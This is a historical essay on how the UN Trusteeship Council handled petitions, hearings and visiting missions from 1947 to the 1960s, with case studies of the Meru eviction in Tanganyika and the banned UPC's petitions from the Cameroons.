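The League of Nations had required the inhabitants of mandates to send petitions through the government holding the mandate. Some Council members wanted to keep this rule in 1947, but the Council also let petitioners hand their petition to a visiting mission or write directly to the UN Secretary-General. A government that received a petition had to forward it promptly, with or without comments. Members also voted 5 to 4 to have the Secretary-General circulate petitions on arrival, so a slow government could delay the examination of a complaint but could not keep other members from reading it.

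Inhabitants could petition through visiting missions instead of writing to New York. *Petition from the Tanganyika African Association, Dodoma, Concerning Tanganyika* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1951), for example, is dated 20 August. A mission forwarded it, and the Secretary-General circulated it on 2 October.

Under rule 84, however, a copy of every petition handed to a mission went to the "competent local authority". This was practical, because local officials often knew the facts and the government's time for commenting began when they received the copy. But the petitioner might be accusing those same officials or their colleagues, and the officials would now know who had complained. Petitioners could not avoid this by writing to New York, because the Administering Authority received those petitions too.

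In 1949 the Secretariat asked the Council what to do when petitioners wanted to hide their names from the local authorities. The Council told the Secretariat to warn petitioners that the authorities would see any circulated petition, and to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead. If they insisted on secrecy, a committee could pass the petition to the Council without the name. This gave some protection to people who knew to ask for it, although the details of a complaint might still identify them. Rule 84 made no such exception for petitions handed to missions.

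Petitioners had some reason to be afraid. After the 1955 mission left Sokodé, in French Togoland, members of one party complained of reprisals. France told the Council that an administrative inquiry had found none, but a magistrate was still investigating one complaint. The alleged attackers were political opponents, so the case does not show that officials punished people for petitioning, but it suggests why someone might not want a complaint to become known locally.

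### What each classification cost the sender

In 1947 the Council considered rejecting many kinds of petition, including anonymous, abusive, trivial and repetitive ones. Most members thought "abusive" and "trivial" were too subjective. The Council kept only what became rule 81, which normally barred petitions against court judgments or about disputes that the territory's courts could hear. People could still petition against a law they thought broke the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if a court had already applied it.

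The Council seldom used rule 81 in its early years. It usually looked for any part of a complaint that the courts could not deal with, then adopted a short resolution leaving the rest to them. The petitioner at least got an answer, but was often sent back to courts that the Administering Authority controlled.

In 1949 a single mission to West Africa brought back 275 petitions. As petitions increased, the Council began to sort them more strictly. From 1952 only specific requests and grievances automatically went through the "established procedure", in which the government commented in writing and the Council adopted a resolution. The table shows the main classes and how many communications a later committee put in each, according to the United Nations.

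| Class | What happened to it | July 1957 to August 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific request or grievance | Separate examination and a resolution | 1,148 |
| General question the Council had already considered, or anonymous message | Circulation to members, then consideration with the annual report or another agenda item | 11,784 |
| Message for information, or one that added nothing new to an earlier petition | Circulation to members only | 691 |
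| "Manifestly inconsequential" petition | An entry in a list, with a short summary | 16 |

People who raised general questions lost the right to an individual answer. The Council told them what it had decided on the subject, and the government did not have to comment on their petition. In 1954 the Standing Committee on Petitions, which examined petitions for the Council, acknowledged that some of these petitions came from important people and organisations. It also accepted that a territory's problems could change and that the Council should consider the inhabitants' views when it returned to those problems. The Secretariat then began listing the issues from these petitions in an annex to its working paper on each territory. This made the complaints easier for members to find, but the petitioners still got no individual reply.

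Some members argued that petitioners might have to stay anonymous to protect themselves, while others thought that a petition by definition needed an identifiable author. The 1952 rules grouped anonymous messages with general questions rather than rejecting them. The Standing Committee could choose to examine any anonymous message separately, as it could with messages sent only for information.

By August 1956 the Council had dealt with 2,624 petitions under the established procedure and 416 general or anonymous ones, according to the United Nations. Somaliland accounted for 704 of the 2,624, the French Cameroons for 703, the two Togolands together for 730, and the four Pacific territories for only 67.

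These totals exclude most of what people sent. The 1955 mission to the Togolands received more than 200,000 communications and forwarded fewer than 100 for circulation. It treated the rest as meant for its own information, which the rules allowed. Most contained slogans or short statements for or against the unification of the Togolands, so the mission had good reason to count them as opinion. But under the same rules, a mission could decide without the sender's agreement that a message was not a petition.

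About 33,000 communications also arrived from the French Cameroons, mostly in large packages. Australia and India sorted them for the Council in 1956. After removing general questions and complaints about riots that the Council had already dealt with, they had 629 specific complaints left. The Council classed 123 of these as inconsequential and accepted 506 as petitions for separate examination.

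In July 1957 the Council set up a two-member Committee on Classification of Communications to do this work regularly. If a petition mainly about politics also described a particular incident, the committee could class the whole petition as general. An arrest or beating might then not be examined separately because the sender had used it to support a demand for independence. When many people complained about the same incident, the committee combined their complaints into one document, using the petitioners' own words and listing their names.

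The new committee also reviewed 1,131 petitions already awaiting examination, nearly all from the French Cameroons. It kept only 173 under the established procedure and recommended that the Council treat 547 as inadmissible under rule 81, which had seldom been used in the past. The Council agreed. By August 1959, the Council had dealt with 3,956 petitions under the established procedure since 1947, about 50 percent more than three years earlier. The number of general and anonymous petitions had risen from 416 to 12,276.

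### From the government's comments to a resolution

Under the 1952 rules, the Administering Authority was to comment on a specific petition within two months "whenever possible". The Standing Committee reported in 1954 that governments rarely met this limit and that some comments did not answer all of the petitioner's points. The Council extended the limit to three months, removed "whenever possible" and asked for complete and precise comments, but set no penalty for missing the limit.

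A government could delay the examination of a petition by not taking part. The Standing Committee left dozens of petitions unexamined because Britain and France would not comment on messages from a banned Cameroonian party. At the Council's first regular session of 1960, the committee left another 295 unexamined because no special representatives had come from the territories concerned, according to the United Nations. The Soviet delegate said the committee should have examined them anyway. At the next session, the committee dealt with most of the petitions on its agenda.

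The Council created the Standing Committee in 1952, after the General Assembly had twice asked it to consider a permanent committee. For each case, the Secretariat summarised the petition and the administering government's comments in a working paper. The committee then questioned the government's representative. Rule 92 entitled the government to send a special representative, but no rule gave the petitioner an equal right to attend. The Secretariat usually drafted the resolution from the committee's discussion, and the committee sent it to the Council with its report.

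The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning the Trust Territory of Togoland under French Administration* (1956), a draft committee report, contains a fairly ordinary case. The regional chairman of a party in Tsévié complained about how police had treated a man named Abalo near a meeting. He also complained that the French district administrator had refused to discuss it with him. France replied in writing that Abalo had been causing a disturbance on the road and insulting the police, and that the petitioner had deliberately distorted the administrator's remarks.

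The committee examined the petition on 19 June 1956. France's special representative said that the police had taken Abalo to the station to identify him and released him immediately, and that he had returned the next day for his bicycle. The representative denied that the police had beaten Abalo, but said that he had resisted them to some extent. The representative also said that the chairman had been so agitated that the administrator had asked him to come back when he was calmer.

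The draft resolution drew the petitioner's attention to France's comments and the special representative's statement, "in particular" that the police had taken Abalo to the station to verify his identity and then released him. It did not mention a beating. The report cites only the French account as evidence of what happened at the station. After the Council adopted a resolution on a petition, rule 93 required the Secretary-General to send the petitioner its decision and the official records of the public meetings on the case. The petitioner could then at least read France's account and write again to dispute it.

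Many resolutions were like this one. According to the United Nations study of practice up to 1954, the Council often either decided that a petition needed no action or drew attention to the government's comments. Sometimes it suggested that the petitioner go to court, or asked the government to investigate and report back. In some cases it recommended a particular measure or asked the government to reconsider a decision.

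The draft report on French Togoland contains some more useful answers. Otto Loga learned that the police had his card, that he could collect it, and that he was not facing prosecution. On the complaints from Sokodé, the draft resolution recommended that France protect freedom of speech and assembly. It also expressed the hope that France would investigate the incidents thoroughly and that the guilty would be punished.

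Even so, the final answer often came from the officials who had made the original decision. France's comments on several of the Togoland petitions simply confirmed what the local authority had said. In a Tanganyika case recorded by the UN Trusteeship Council, a Mr Houser objected to a decision about him. Britain replied that the territory's government had fully considered his objections, was satisfied with its decision and did not intend to change it. Britain added that the law left the matter to the Governor, acting on the advice of his Executive Council, and that it would be improper for Britain to intervene.

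The Council could also check what governments did afterwards. In early 1952 the General Assembly asked governments to report every year on what they had done about recommendations on petitions, unless the Council decided this was unnecessary. The Standing Committee advised the Council on which cases to exempt, and in one report on Tanganyika it recommended exempting all fourteen resolutions. An exemption was reasonable if a resolution asked the government to do nothing, but it also meant the Council had no report to check.

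### Speaking to the Council

Petitioners could ask to speak to the Council in support of a written petition or, in exceptional cases, without one. Between sessions, the President could grant a hearing, but first had to ask the Administering Authority whether there were substantial reasons for the Council to discuss the request. The Council voted on all other requests.

| Period | Requests | Granted |
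|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1954 | 26 | 18 |
| 1955 and 1956 | 14 | 6 |
| 1957 to August 1959 | 15 | 11 |

The success rate was lower in 1955 and 1956 almost entirely because of the French Cameroons, which accounted for seven of the eight refusals in those years and all four in the following period. People with other concerns were usually granted a hearing. By contrast, the General Assembly's Fourth Committee had granted every request it received up to 1954.

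The Council gave various reasons for refusing hearings. In 1953 it decided that hearing four petitioners from Ruanda-Urundi would not help them. In 1954 it refused an organisation from the French Cameroons by 6 votes to 5, with 1 abstention. Opponents of the request said the Assembly's Fourth Committee had just heard the same views, and members used a similar argument against three requests in 1958. A petitioner who had been heard by the Assembly could therefore find it harder to get a hearing at the Council, which examined conditions in the territory in more detail.

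Hearings mostly helped organisations with political demands. All six requests for hearings the Council granted in 1955 and 1956 concerned general questions, and all came from residents of the territories. Earlier petitioners had also spoken mainly about general conditions, although the Council heard Meru farmers about their land. Petitioners could make a statement and answer questions, but the Council refused one petitioner's request to join the rest of its discussion without a vote. After a hearing on general conditions, the Council usually adopted no separate resolution but took the speaker's views into account when it examined the territory. A 1956 hearing of petitioners from the French Cameroons was an exception and led to recommendations to France.

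In 1958, during discussion of a request for a hearing, Britain questioned whether the Council needed to hear people who lived outside the territories. India and the Soviet Union replied that the rules did not distinguish between residents and others. Australia worried about "a stream of petitioners" living near UN headquarters. The Council granted the request without opposition, so people who could not afford to travel from a territory might still have someone in New York speak for them.

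### The end of the two committees

When a territory left trusteeship, the Council closed the territory's unfinished cases. After French Cameroon became independent on 1 January 1960, the Council decided that 95 specific petitions and nearly 2,000 general ones needed no further action, although the petitioners had waited a long time for an examination and never received one. France no longer governed the territory, so the Council could not ask it to put anything right there.

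In 1961 India proposed abolishing the Standing Committee because it expected few new petitions. The Soviet delegate agreed, saying that examination had become "a mere formality" and often consisted of drawing the petitioner's attention to the government's comments. He also pointed out that the committee did not meet between sessions. Australia thought the committee could still be useful. The Council abolished the Committee on Classification that year. In 1962, with only three trust territories left and ten petitions to consider, it abolished the Standing Committee too. The full Council then examined petitions. At its next four regular sessions it considered twenty petitions and adopted no resolutions on them.

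## Two tests of the right to petition

Governments could settle many petitions, or at least explain them away, without changing their policies. The Meru of Tanganyika and the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a nationalist party in the Cameroons, asked for changes in policy. Britain answered the Meru petition but refused to return the land they wanted back. France and Britain eventually stopped answering the party's petitions, and the Council's committee then left many of them unexamined.

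### The eviction from Engare Nanyuki

The Meru lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika, above a ring of European farms that dated from German rule. In 1929 and 1930 they bought two former German farms at Engare Nanyuki, on the north-eastern side of the mountain. A 1947 report by a judge, Mark Wilson, set out a plan to redistribute land around Mount Meru and Kilimanjaro. It proposed a single block of European cattle ranches between the two mountains, so the Meru at Engare Nanyuki would have to leave. In exchange the tribe would receive about 11,000 acres of European-held land, and the government would prepare an area called Kingori for the displaced families, with piped water and cattle dips.

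*Meru* (1953), an anonymous letter from Arusha, the nearest town, gives a detailed outside account and was later released by the CIA. The writer had toured the area with a British official and distrusted the petitioners' figures, but also criticised the plan. The plan's supporters argued that a wholly European block would make cattle disease easier to control. The writer replied that this assumed Africans could not ranch to European standards, although Meru farmers nearby grew coffee as well as their European neighbours did. Local officials had also opposed the plan, and blamed it on a group of settlers and the Veterinary Department.

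In August 1951 the Meru Citizens' Union, a new organisation that defended the tribe's land, petitioned the Trusteeship Council to ask Britain to drop the move. Tanganyika's legislature then passed a special ordinance permitting the removal, and between 17 November and 12 December officials cleared the two farms, destroyed almost 500 huts and impounded livestock. The Council did not take up the petition until June 1952.

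In July 1952 Fenner Brockway, a member of the British parliament, asked whether the government had evicted the Meru while their appeal was pending and against the advice of a UN mission. The Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, replied that he did not think this was "an accurate description of events" (Hansard, 1952). The dates support Brockway on the timing, so Lyttelton may have been disputing the claim about the mission.

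The British delegation sent its written comments on 22 December 1951, ten days after the clearance ended. The comments, which appear in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952), still referred to the people "at present living" at Engare Nanyuki and did not mention the use of force. Britain argued that the move was part of a bargain that benefited the whole tribe, that the "Native Authority" had accepted it, and that nobody had protested until very recently. It suggested that the Council take no action. But the Native Authority was one man, Chief Sante, who agreed reluctantly and, according to *Meru*, against the overwhelming opposition of his people.

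The two sides also disagreed about how many people had to move. Britain counted 350 taxpayers and their families, and objected that the petition claimed 3,000 families. A year later the petitioners put the number at 3,000 people and Britain put it at 1,500. They disagreed even more about the land. The two farms covered 5,800 acres, but the petitioners said the Meru had lost 78,000. The UN General Assembly's minutes, *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952), partly explain the difference. Kirilo Japhet, the union's secretary, said that the government had cleared a much larger area around the farms, and cited a newspaper announcement that 78,000 acres would go to thirteen Europeans.

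Some of the petitioners' other claims are harder to defend. According to the Arusha letter, they told the Council that the eviction had caused one death, and told the Fourth Committee a few months later that sixty-four people had died. The Council could not easily check any of this from New York, and its next visiting mission did not reach Tanganyika until 1954.

### Regret from the Council, nothing from the Assembly

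Kirilo and Earle Seaton, a lawyer from the nearby town of Moshi, travelled to New York to speak for the Meru. The Standing Committee on Petitions examined their case at three meetings in July 1952. Britain did not sit on the committee. *Sixteenth report of the standing committee on petitions* (Peachey, 1955) lists its members as Australia, China, El Salvador, New Zealand, the Soviet Union and the United States.

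On 22 July the full Council adopted a resolution, which Hansard reprints. The Council regretted that Britain had moved the Meru and had used force to do it. It urged Britain to pay generous compensation, and said that in future no government should move a settled African community without "a clear expression of their collective consent". But it accepted that the wider plan benefited most people in the area, and it did not ask Britain to return the land. It also recommended a stronger "educational campaign" to persuade the Meru to move to the new areas. The Governor of Tanganyika told the territory's legislature that nothing in the resolution conflicted with existing policy. That was hard to reconcile with the passage on consent, which would have ruled out the eviction.

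The Meru did better in the Fourth Committee. Kirilo told its members on 1 December that Engare Nanyuki had a river, while Kingori had tsetse fly and depended on scarce rain. He said the Meru did not regard Kingori as new land because they had always kept it in reserve. Britain's delegate, Mathieson, replied that a survey had found Kingori more productive once it had piped water. He also said the plan took more land from Europeans than from Africans, and that the Council had rejected a European farmer's petition. The Committee voted 32 to 17 to invite Britain to return the land immediately and compensate the Meru. It also wanted Britain to suspend any redistribution of land that required forcible evictions. According to Hansard, Lyttelton told parliament that the trusteeship agreement gave Britain "full powers of administration" in Tanganyika.

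| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1952 | Trusteeship Council | Regret the eviction and urge compensation | 8–1–2 | Adopted |
| December 1952 | Fourth Committee | Invite Britain to return the land | 32–17–3 | Sent to the Assembly |
| 21 December 1952 | General Assembly | Invite Britain to return the land | 28–20–10 | Failed; needed two thirds |
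| 21 December 1952 | General Assembly | Compromise without return of the land | 21–21–16 | Failed; needed two thirds |
| July 1953 | Trusteeship Council | Note Kirilo's new statement | 6–0–4 | Adopted |

The UN General Assembly's *Plenary Meeting* (1952) records the final debate. Britain's delegate, Lloyd, said that his government had no obligation to obey the proposed resolution and would not carry it out. He argued that every government sometimes had to take land in the public interest, and pointed out that African ministers in the Gold Coast were having diseased cocoa trees cut down against the farmers' wishes. Guatemala's delegate, Mendoza, answered that the proposal left Britain free to expropriate the land later through proper legal procedure. He objected to an eviction without a warrant from a court or similar authority. Kirilo had already told the Fourth Committee that the special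 ordinance left the courts unable to intervene.

Sweden's delegate, Skottsberg-Åhman, thought the Assembly knew too little to choose between two contradictory accounts. She also said the Meru would gain nothing from a resolution that remained "on paper only". Britain had announced that it would not comply, which gave other states a reason to vote against the request.

Sweden and six other states offered a compromise that called for compensation, further talks and perhaps an experimental farm where the Meru could learn modern cattle-raising. Britain promised not to vote against it, but most of the states that wanted the land returned did. Mendoza preferred no resolution to one that endorsed the eviction, because the Assembly could then return to the case. The Dutch delegate, Riemens, blamed these states for leaving the Meru with nothing, and said they should have foreseen that their own proposal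 would fail. He was right about the numbers, since even the 32 to 17 vote in the Committee fell just short of two thirds. Still, the compromise mostly repeated the Council's July resolution, so the Meru probably lost little when it failed.

The two-stage procedure was also hard on the petitioners because a Committee vote could raise their hopes before the Assembly had decided. According to the Arusha letter, one leader of the Meru Citizens' Union celebrated the Committee's vote and refused to believe a missionary's wife who warned him that the Assembly might decide differently.

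### What the Meru gained without the land

Kirilo appealed to the Council again on 9 July 1953. He said the tribe would not accept compensation, and asked members "to tell me what to tell my people". The Council noted his statement and adjourned the debate. He went home soon afterwards without the land, planning another trip to New York.

By then the Meru had made some political gains at home. Chief Sante, who had accepted the land plan, resigned in late 1952. The government then set up a committee to write a new constitution for the tribe, and let the Meru Citizens' Union nominate sixteen of the committee's eighteen members. The tribe's traditional leaders still controlled who could stand for chief, but on 25 July 1953 Meru taxpayers chose between two candidates by secret ballot, the first such election they had held. According to *Meru*, the government obviously meant the constitution to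 calm anger over the eviction. The eviction and the union's organising in Tanganyika probably did more than the petition to cause that anger, although the hearings kept the dispute in public view.

Kirilo also took the case around the rest of Tanganyika with the support of the Tanganyika African Association, whose leaders included Julius Nyerere, later the country's first president. The case soon became a rallying point for the nationalist movement, according to The Citizen's *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, which is based on a journalist's conversation with the elderly Kirilo. The article wrongly states that the UN passed a resolution in favour of the Meru, which Britain then ignored. A passage in nTZ's *Meru Land Case*, from a book by the historian Thomas Spear, calls the case the "death knell for colonialism" in the territory. That is a lot to attribute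 to one dispute a decade before independence, but the case plausibly gave nationalists a grievance that people across Tanganyika could understand.

The petition may also have done harm. The letter's writer thought UN attention had raised the Meru's hopes and hardened their resistance. Only one Meru claimed compensation for the move, and only twenty-one families went directly to Kingori. But the others may have refused on principle, since taking the money could have looked like accepting the loss of the land.

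### A party that petitioned in bulk

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC) wanted independence and the reunification of the French and British Cameroons. It encouraged its local branches to petition, and many did. One handwritten example, the UPC's *Petition*, came from a neighbourhood committee in the port of Douala that was protesting against France's ban on the party. Its members had called a special general meeting after learning the news, and they appealed to the Cameroons' status as a territory under international trusteeship. A UN Trusteeship Council committee paper lists other petitions from UPC central committees and from individuals.

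*African Activists in Independence-Era United Nations Trust Territories* (Terretta, 2013) argues that nationalists in these territories used the language of human rights to take part in world politics. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights applied to everyone, whatever the legal status of their territory. Activists could combine it with the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreements to claim self-determination. This helps explain why UPC members wrote to New York about a ban France had imposed. They were claiming rights they believed France had accepted when it took on the trusteeship.

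France had objected to the UPC's access to the UN well before it banned the party. After a UPC representative spoke to the Fourth Committee in 1952, France's delegate, Pignon, told the UN General Assembly that such hearings gave an extremist party material for propaganda. He refused to answer the allegations there and saved France's detailed reply for the Trusteeship Council.

France dissolved the UPC by decree on 13 July 1955. According to the United Nations, a visiting mission that arrived that autumn refused to accept communications sent through the dissolved organisations, which went to UN headquarters instead. These and others that the mission had been unable to read individually came to roughly 33,000 communications. From them, the Council accepted only 506 petitions, about 1.5 percent, for separate examination. The general questions it did not answer individually included the political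 future of the Cameroons, the subject the UPC most wanted to discuss.

The Council also had trouble replying to the petitions it did examine, because many letters to the dissolved organisations came back undeliverable. Some members of the Standing Committee on Petitions also thought the Council could not write to bodies without legal standing. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, India agreed, and the Secretary-General followed their advice. This was sensible, but the signatories could be hard to find because France had just outlawed their party.

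The Council at first continued to deal with the party's complaints after the ban. On 12 July 1957 it adopted a single resolution on fourteen petitions from the UPC's chairman and vice-chairman, which are listed in the Council's *Petition from the Chairman of the Union des populations du Cameroun* (1957).

### When the governments stopped answering

On 17 December 1957 Britain told the Council that it would not recognise or comment on any petition about the British Cameroons from the UPC, its members or its affiliates if it was dated after 30 May that year. By then three organisations had been dissolved in the British territory too. France gave a legal reason for its own refusal, saying it regretted that it could not consider a document from an organisation prohibited by law or from anyone claiming to belong to one.

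Both refusals covered individuals as well as the party. Someone who complained about an arrest or a beating could lose the chance to have the complaint examined by writing as a UPC member. As with the hearings the Council had refused in 1956, France based its argument on its own ban, and many of the petitioners were complaining about that ban and what followed it.

According to the United Nations, the Standing Committee left 82 petitions unexamined at the Council's session in early 1958 because of these refusals. Of these, 40 came from the British Cameroons, 21 were about the French Cameroons and 21 were about both. The committee examined another 28 only in part. The Council reported the problem to the General Assembly, but France did not change its position. In mid-1959 France gave the same reason again, and the committee left 59 more petitions unexamined.

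Some complaints still reached the Council through other groups. One Council document combines 53 petitions from August to October 1958 and includes extracts about particular incidents. Only three of the petitioners wrote as members of the UPC or its women's organisation, while thirty-one belonged to local committees of another party, One Kamerun. Forty of the petitions came from the British side of the border.

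The Soviet delegate argued in 1959 that the committee and the Council should have examined the 59 petitions without France's comments. He said that more than 700 other petitions from the French Cameroons, on which the Council had just adopted resolutions, had not been properly examined either. He blamed France for not cooperating and the committee for handling them badly. The French delegate replied that his government had investigated the petitions and made a special representative available. The committee's chair said that the committee had examined them strictly according to the rules.

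The chair's answer did not settle whether the committee had to stop when a government refused to comment. Article 87 of the Charter allowed the Council to examine petitions "in consultation with" the Administering Authority. The Soviet position fits those words at least as well as the committee's practice does, since the Council could consult a government by asking for its comments and giving it time to reply. It could then have examined the petition with whatever information it had and noted the government's silence in its resolution. The committee instead waited for an answer, which let the government being complained about decide whether the petition was examined.

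Britain did not have this advantage in the Meru case. It defended itself in writing and in person and kept the land, but the Council expressed regret and the Fourth Committee asked it to return the land. Britain and France avoided even that much criticism over the UPC's petitions by refusing to comment.

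## How visiting missions worked

A visiting mission let members of the Trusteeship Council see a territory and talk to its people there, instead of relying on what governments and petitioners sent to New York. Article 87(c) of the UN Charter provided for periodic visits "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". Rules 94 to 99 of the United Nations rules of procedure (1952 edition) required the Council to arrange visits to every territory, choose each mission's members and write their instructions. The UN paid all expenses, including travel, but local officials had to arrange lodging, meals and vehicles.

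Each year the Council normally sent a mission to one of three regions (East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific), so a territory could expect a visit about every three years. For each mission the Council asked two administering and two non-administering states to nominate one person each, and confirmed the four nominees. According to the United Nations, the nominees usually came from those states' delegations to the Council. UN staff travelled with them, and local officials assisted them.

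Rule 96 made mission members answerable only to the Council during a visit, so they were not supposed to take orders from their own governments. But a delegate often went back to speaking for his government in the Council afterwards, which may have limited how freely he wrote.

Rules 94 to 99 did not bar a government from supplying a member of a mission to its own territory, but this was rare. United Nations lists of the seven missions from 1955 to 1959 show only one case. Sir John Macpherson, a Briton, chaired the 1956 mission to the Pacific. That mission visited Nauru, which Australia governed partly on Britain's behalf.

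### A few weeks every three years

The United Nations recorded how long each mission stayed.

| Mission | Territory | Days in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| Togolands, 1955 | Togoland (British) | 16 |
| Togolands, 1955 | Togoland (French) | 19 |
| Cameroons, 1955 | Cameroons (British) | 17 |
| Cameroons, 1955 | Cameroons (French) | 32 |
| Pacific, 1956 | Pacific Islands | 28 |
| Pacific, 1956 | New Guinea | 35 |
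| Pacific, 1956 | Western Samoa | 13 |

The Togolands mission also spent 10 days in the Gold Coast, from which Britain administered British Togoland, and the Cameroons mission spent 5 days in Nigeria. Later visits were of similar length. The 1957 mission stayed in Tanganyika for 40 days, less than 4 percent of a three-year cycle. The 1958 mission spent 23 days in the French Cameroons, nine fewer than in 1955.

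After a visit, the mission adopted a report on each territory. Under rule 99, the Secretary-General sent it to the Administering Authority and the other members of the Council, usually at the same time. The mission decided when to release it to the public, usually two to four weeks later. The Council then examined the report together with the Administering Authority's observations and next annual report on the territory. Sometimes this happened quickly. The 1956 Pacific mission finished its visits in May, and the Council had its reports at the session that opened in June. Another mission travelled from July to October 1954, but the Council did not examine its report on Somaliland until mid-1955.

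The Council usually ended by noting the report, inviting the government to give the mission's conclusions "careful consideration", and having the report printed with the government's written comments, which let readers compare the two accounts. The Council could also use a mission's findings in its own recommendations on the territory, but it did not have to follow the mission's advice.

### Expected visitors without a court's powers

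The government agreed to a mission's dates, and its local officials drew up most of the programme and accompanied the visitors, so the mission could not make surprise inspections. Officials had time to repair a school or warn a hospital, and the mission might never learn what the place had looked like a month earlier.

Advance notice also helped the inhabitants, who could write down their complaints and ask to speak to the mission. The Council sometimes relied on them to do this. In January 1955 it refused three petitioners from the French Cameroons a hearing in New York and suggested that they take their grievances to the next mission.

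A mission's members were government nominees, and rules 94 to 99 did not give them a court's powers to summon witnesses, demand documents or order a remedy. They could hear complaints in person, but under rule 89 a record of what people said went to the local authorities, as did copies of written petitions. The mission also had to consult the government's local representative before commenting on a complaint.

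### The 1952 mission to West Africa

UN members had for some time discussed how missions should work. The UN General Assembly passed resolution 434 (V) on the subject on 2 December 1950 by 41 votes to none, according to the voting record in its *Organization and methods of functioning of visiting missions* (1950). Australia and Belgium, which both administered territories, were among the 14 states that abstained. The UN Trusteeship Council followed with its own resolution, *Organization and methods of functioning of visiting missions* (1951), on 6 June 1951. The Council and two of its committees had also called for flexible itineraries.

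The mission that toured the two Togolands and the two Cameroons in 1952 had little flexibility in its schedule. Its members unanimously adopted the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on Procedures of Visiting Missions* (1953), which describes how local authorities had usually fixed the programme for each place in advance and made appointments with schools, hospitals and organisations. The mission could not easily change these plans without upsetting the people who were expecting it.

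On a normal day, the mission left one town early in the morning and reached the next at about noon or later, where officials and chiefs greeted it. It then looked around the area, collected written communications and heard people speak until nearly dark. Afterward the members went to a reception, a dinner or both, which ended late. They had no time to discuss what they had seen, and most places had no electric light to read by. To cover more ground, they split into two groups seven or eight times out of ten.

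The mission blamed its busy schedule on the difficulty of arranging transport and accommodation, and on a natural wish to show it everything. It did not accuse anyone of keeping it busy on purpose, and it praised the liaison officers for tactfully cancelling some engagements that it could not keep. Its account is probably fair, but a government with something to hide could have arranged much the same programme, and the visitors would have had trouble telling the difference.

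The mission's crowded schedule left little time to deal with complaints. It received 425 communications during its first four days, in Lomé, the capital of French Togoland, and more than 300 a day on some later days. It received 4,235 in total and eventually forwarded 120 of them to the Secretary-General as petitions.

| Territory | Communications received | Forwarded as petitions |
|---|---|---|
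| Togoland (French) | 2,794 | 26 |
| Togoland (British) | 645 | 6 |
| Cameroons (French) | 728 | 77 |
| Cameroons (British) | 68 | 11 |

The numbers were unusually high because the Council had also told this mission to study whether to unify the Togolands, and with them the Ewe, a people divided by the border. Many communications were very short and expressed similar opinions on that question. The mission kept most of these for its own information and summarised the main organisations' views in a special report. As a result, it forwarded less than 1 percent of the communications from the Togolands but about 11 percent of those from the Cameroons.

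The mission was also supposed to investigate important petitions on the spot. UN staff tried to summarise and sort the papers as they came in, but the mission had usually moved on by the time they finished. Apart from the most important papers on unification, the mission did not meet to discuss the Togoland communications until it reached Ngaoundéré, in the French Cameroons, when it was too late to question a complainant in Togoland or visit the scene of an incident. It could not study all the written complaints locally, except where people had also spoken to it in person. In many cases it later obtained written comments from the governments, which the Council could have requested from New York.

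The members did much of the remaining sorting themselves at UN headquarters, although this delayed their reports. They thought that, having just seen the territories, they could judge the complaints better than the Council's Standing Committee on Petitions, which might not include anyone from the mission. This had happened with the petitions from the 1949 visit to West Africa.

### What the mission proposed

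The 1952 mission wanted local authorities to show it the proposed programme for each place some days ahead, so that it could decline the less important engagements before anyone had made firm arrangements and leave time for complaints. It also agreed with one of the Council's committees that missions should avoid retracing their predecessors' routes where possible. They could leave out places that an earlier mission had seen if no major problem or development had arisen there since. Officials and inhabitants tended to expect every mission to revisit all the old places and see new ones as well.

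The UN Trusteeship Council report mainly proposed that missions reserve fixed periods at regular intervals for reading communications and investigating the more important petitions. A single period at the start would miss everything that arrived later, and one at the end would come after the mission had left most of the complainants. The report suggested a day or two of sorting on arrival, followed by longer stops in the more important places. It also suggested that local administrations announce a date, before the mission arrived, by which people should preferably hand in their communications. Some administrations had already done this.

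These were sensible changes, but several depended on the officials whose work the mission was inspecting. An early deadline for complaints would give the mission more time to read them but could discourage people who heard about the visit late. The mission did not ask for more days in the territories, so longer stops would probably mean seeing fewer places.

In 1955 the Council sent separate missions to the Togolands and the Cameroons because of the dispute over Togoland's future, so each mission had two territories to cover instead of four. Even with the extra time, the Cameroons mission still received more communications than it could look at individually.

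### Special investigations and the Togoland dispute

A regular visit might come years after the event people wanted investigated. The Meru, for example, waited more than two years after their eviction. Rule 97 allowed the Council to conduct special investigations or inquiries sooner if conditions in a territory made them desirable, but only with the Administering Authority's agreement. By 1956 the Council had never appointed a special mission under this rule, and the United Nations record shows none in the next three years either.

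In December 1954, the General Assembly asked for a "special mission" to study the future of British Togoland and the question of unification in time for its next session, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *The Togoland Unification Problem and the Future of Togoland under British Administration* (1955). Britain had announced that it could not go on governing the territory as part of the Gold Coast once the Gold Coast became independent. El Salvador, India and Syria proposed one mission with two distinct sets of functions, the special study and the regular visit.

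France would accept the study only as part of a regular visit. Its delegate argued that Article 87(c) allowed the Council to send no other kind of mission. The United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1955) gives the date of this argument as 11 March 1955.

Article 87(c) gives the narrower reading some support, since it is the only part of the Article that mentions visits and it calls them "periodic". The wider reading relies on Article 87(d), which allows "these and other actions in conformity with the terms of the trusteeship agreements". The Council had evidently assumed that it could send other missions, because rule 97 provided for special investigations, rule 98 for their costs and rule 84 for petitions handed to "other official missions". Rules of procedure cannot add to the Charter, but these show how the Council understood its powers before the dispute.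 The wider reading therefore seems stronger, provided that the territory's trusteeship agreement did not rule out such a mission.

France could have refused a special mission on either reading, because rule 97 required its agreement. But a government that refused under rule 97 might have to explain why conditions in its territory did not justify an investigation. On the narrow reading, France could simply answer that the Charter did not allow one.

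The Council avoided choosing between the two readings. The UN Trusteeship Council's *The Togoland Unification Problem and the Future of the Trust Territory* records that France's amendment based the mission on "Article 87 c". The compromise the Council adopted three days later cited only Article 87, so members on both sides could accept it without giving up their interpretation. At its next session, the Council gave the mission the instructions for a regular visit and separately requested a special report on Togoland by 1 November.

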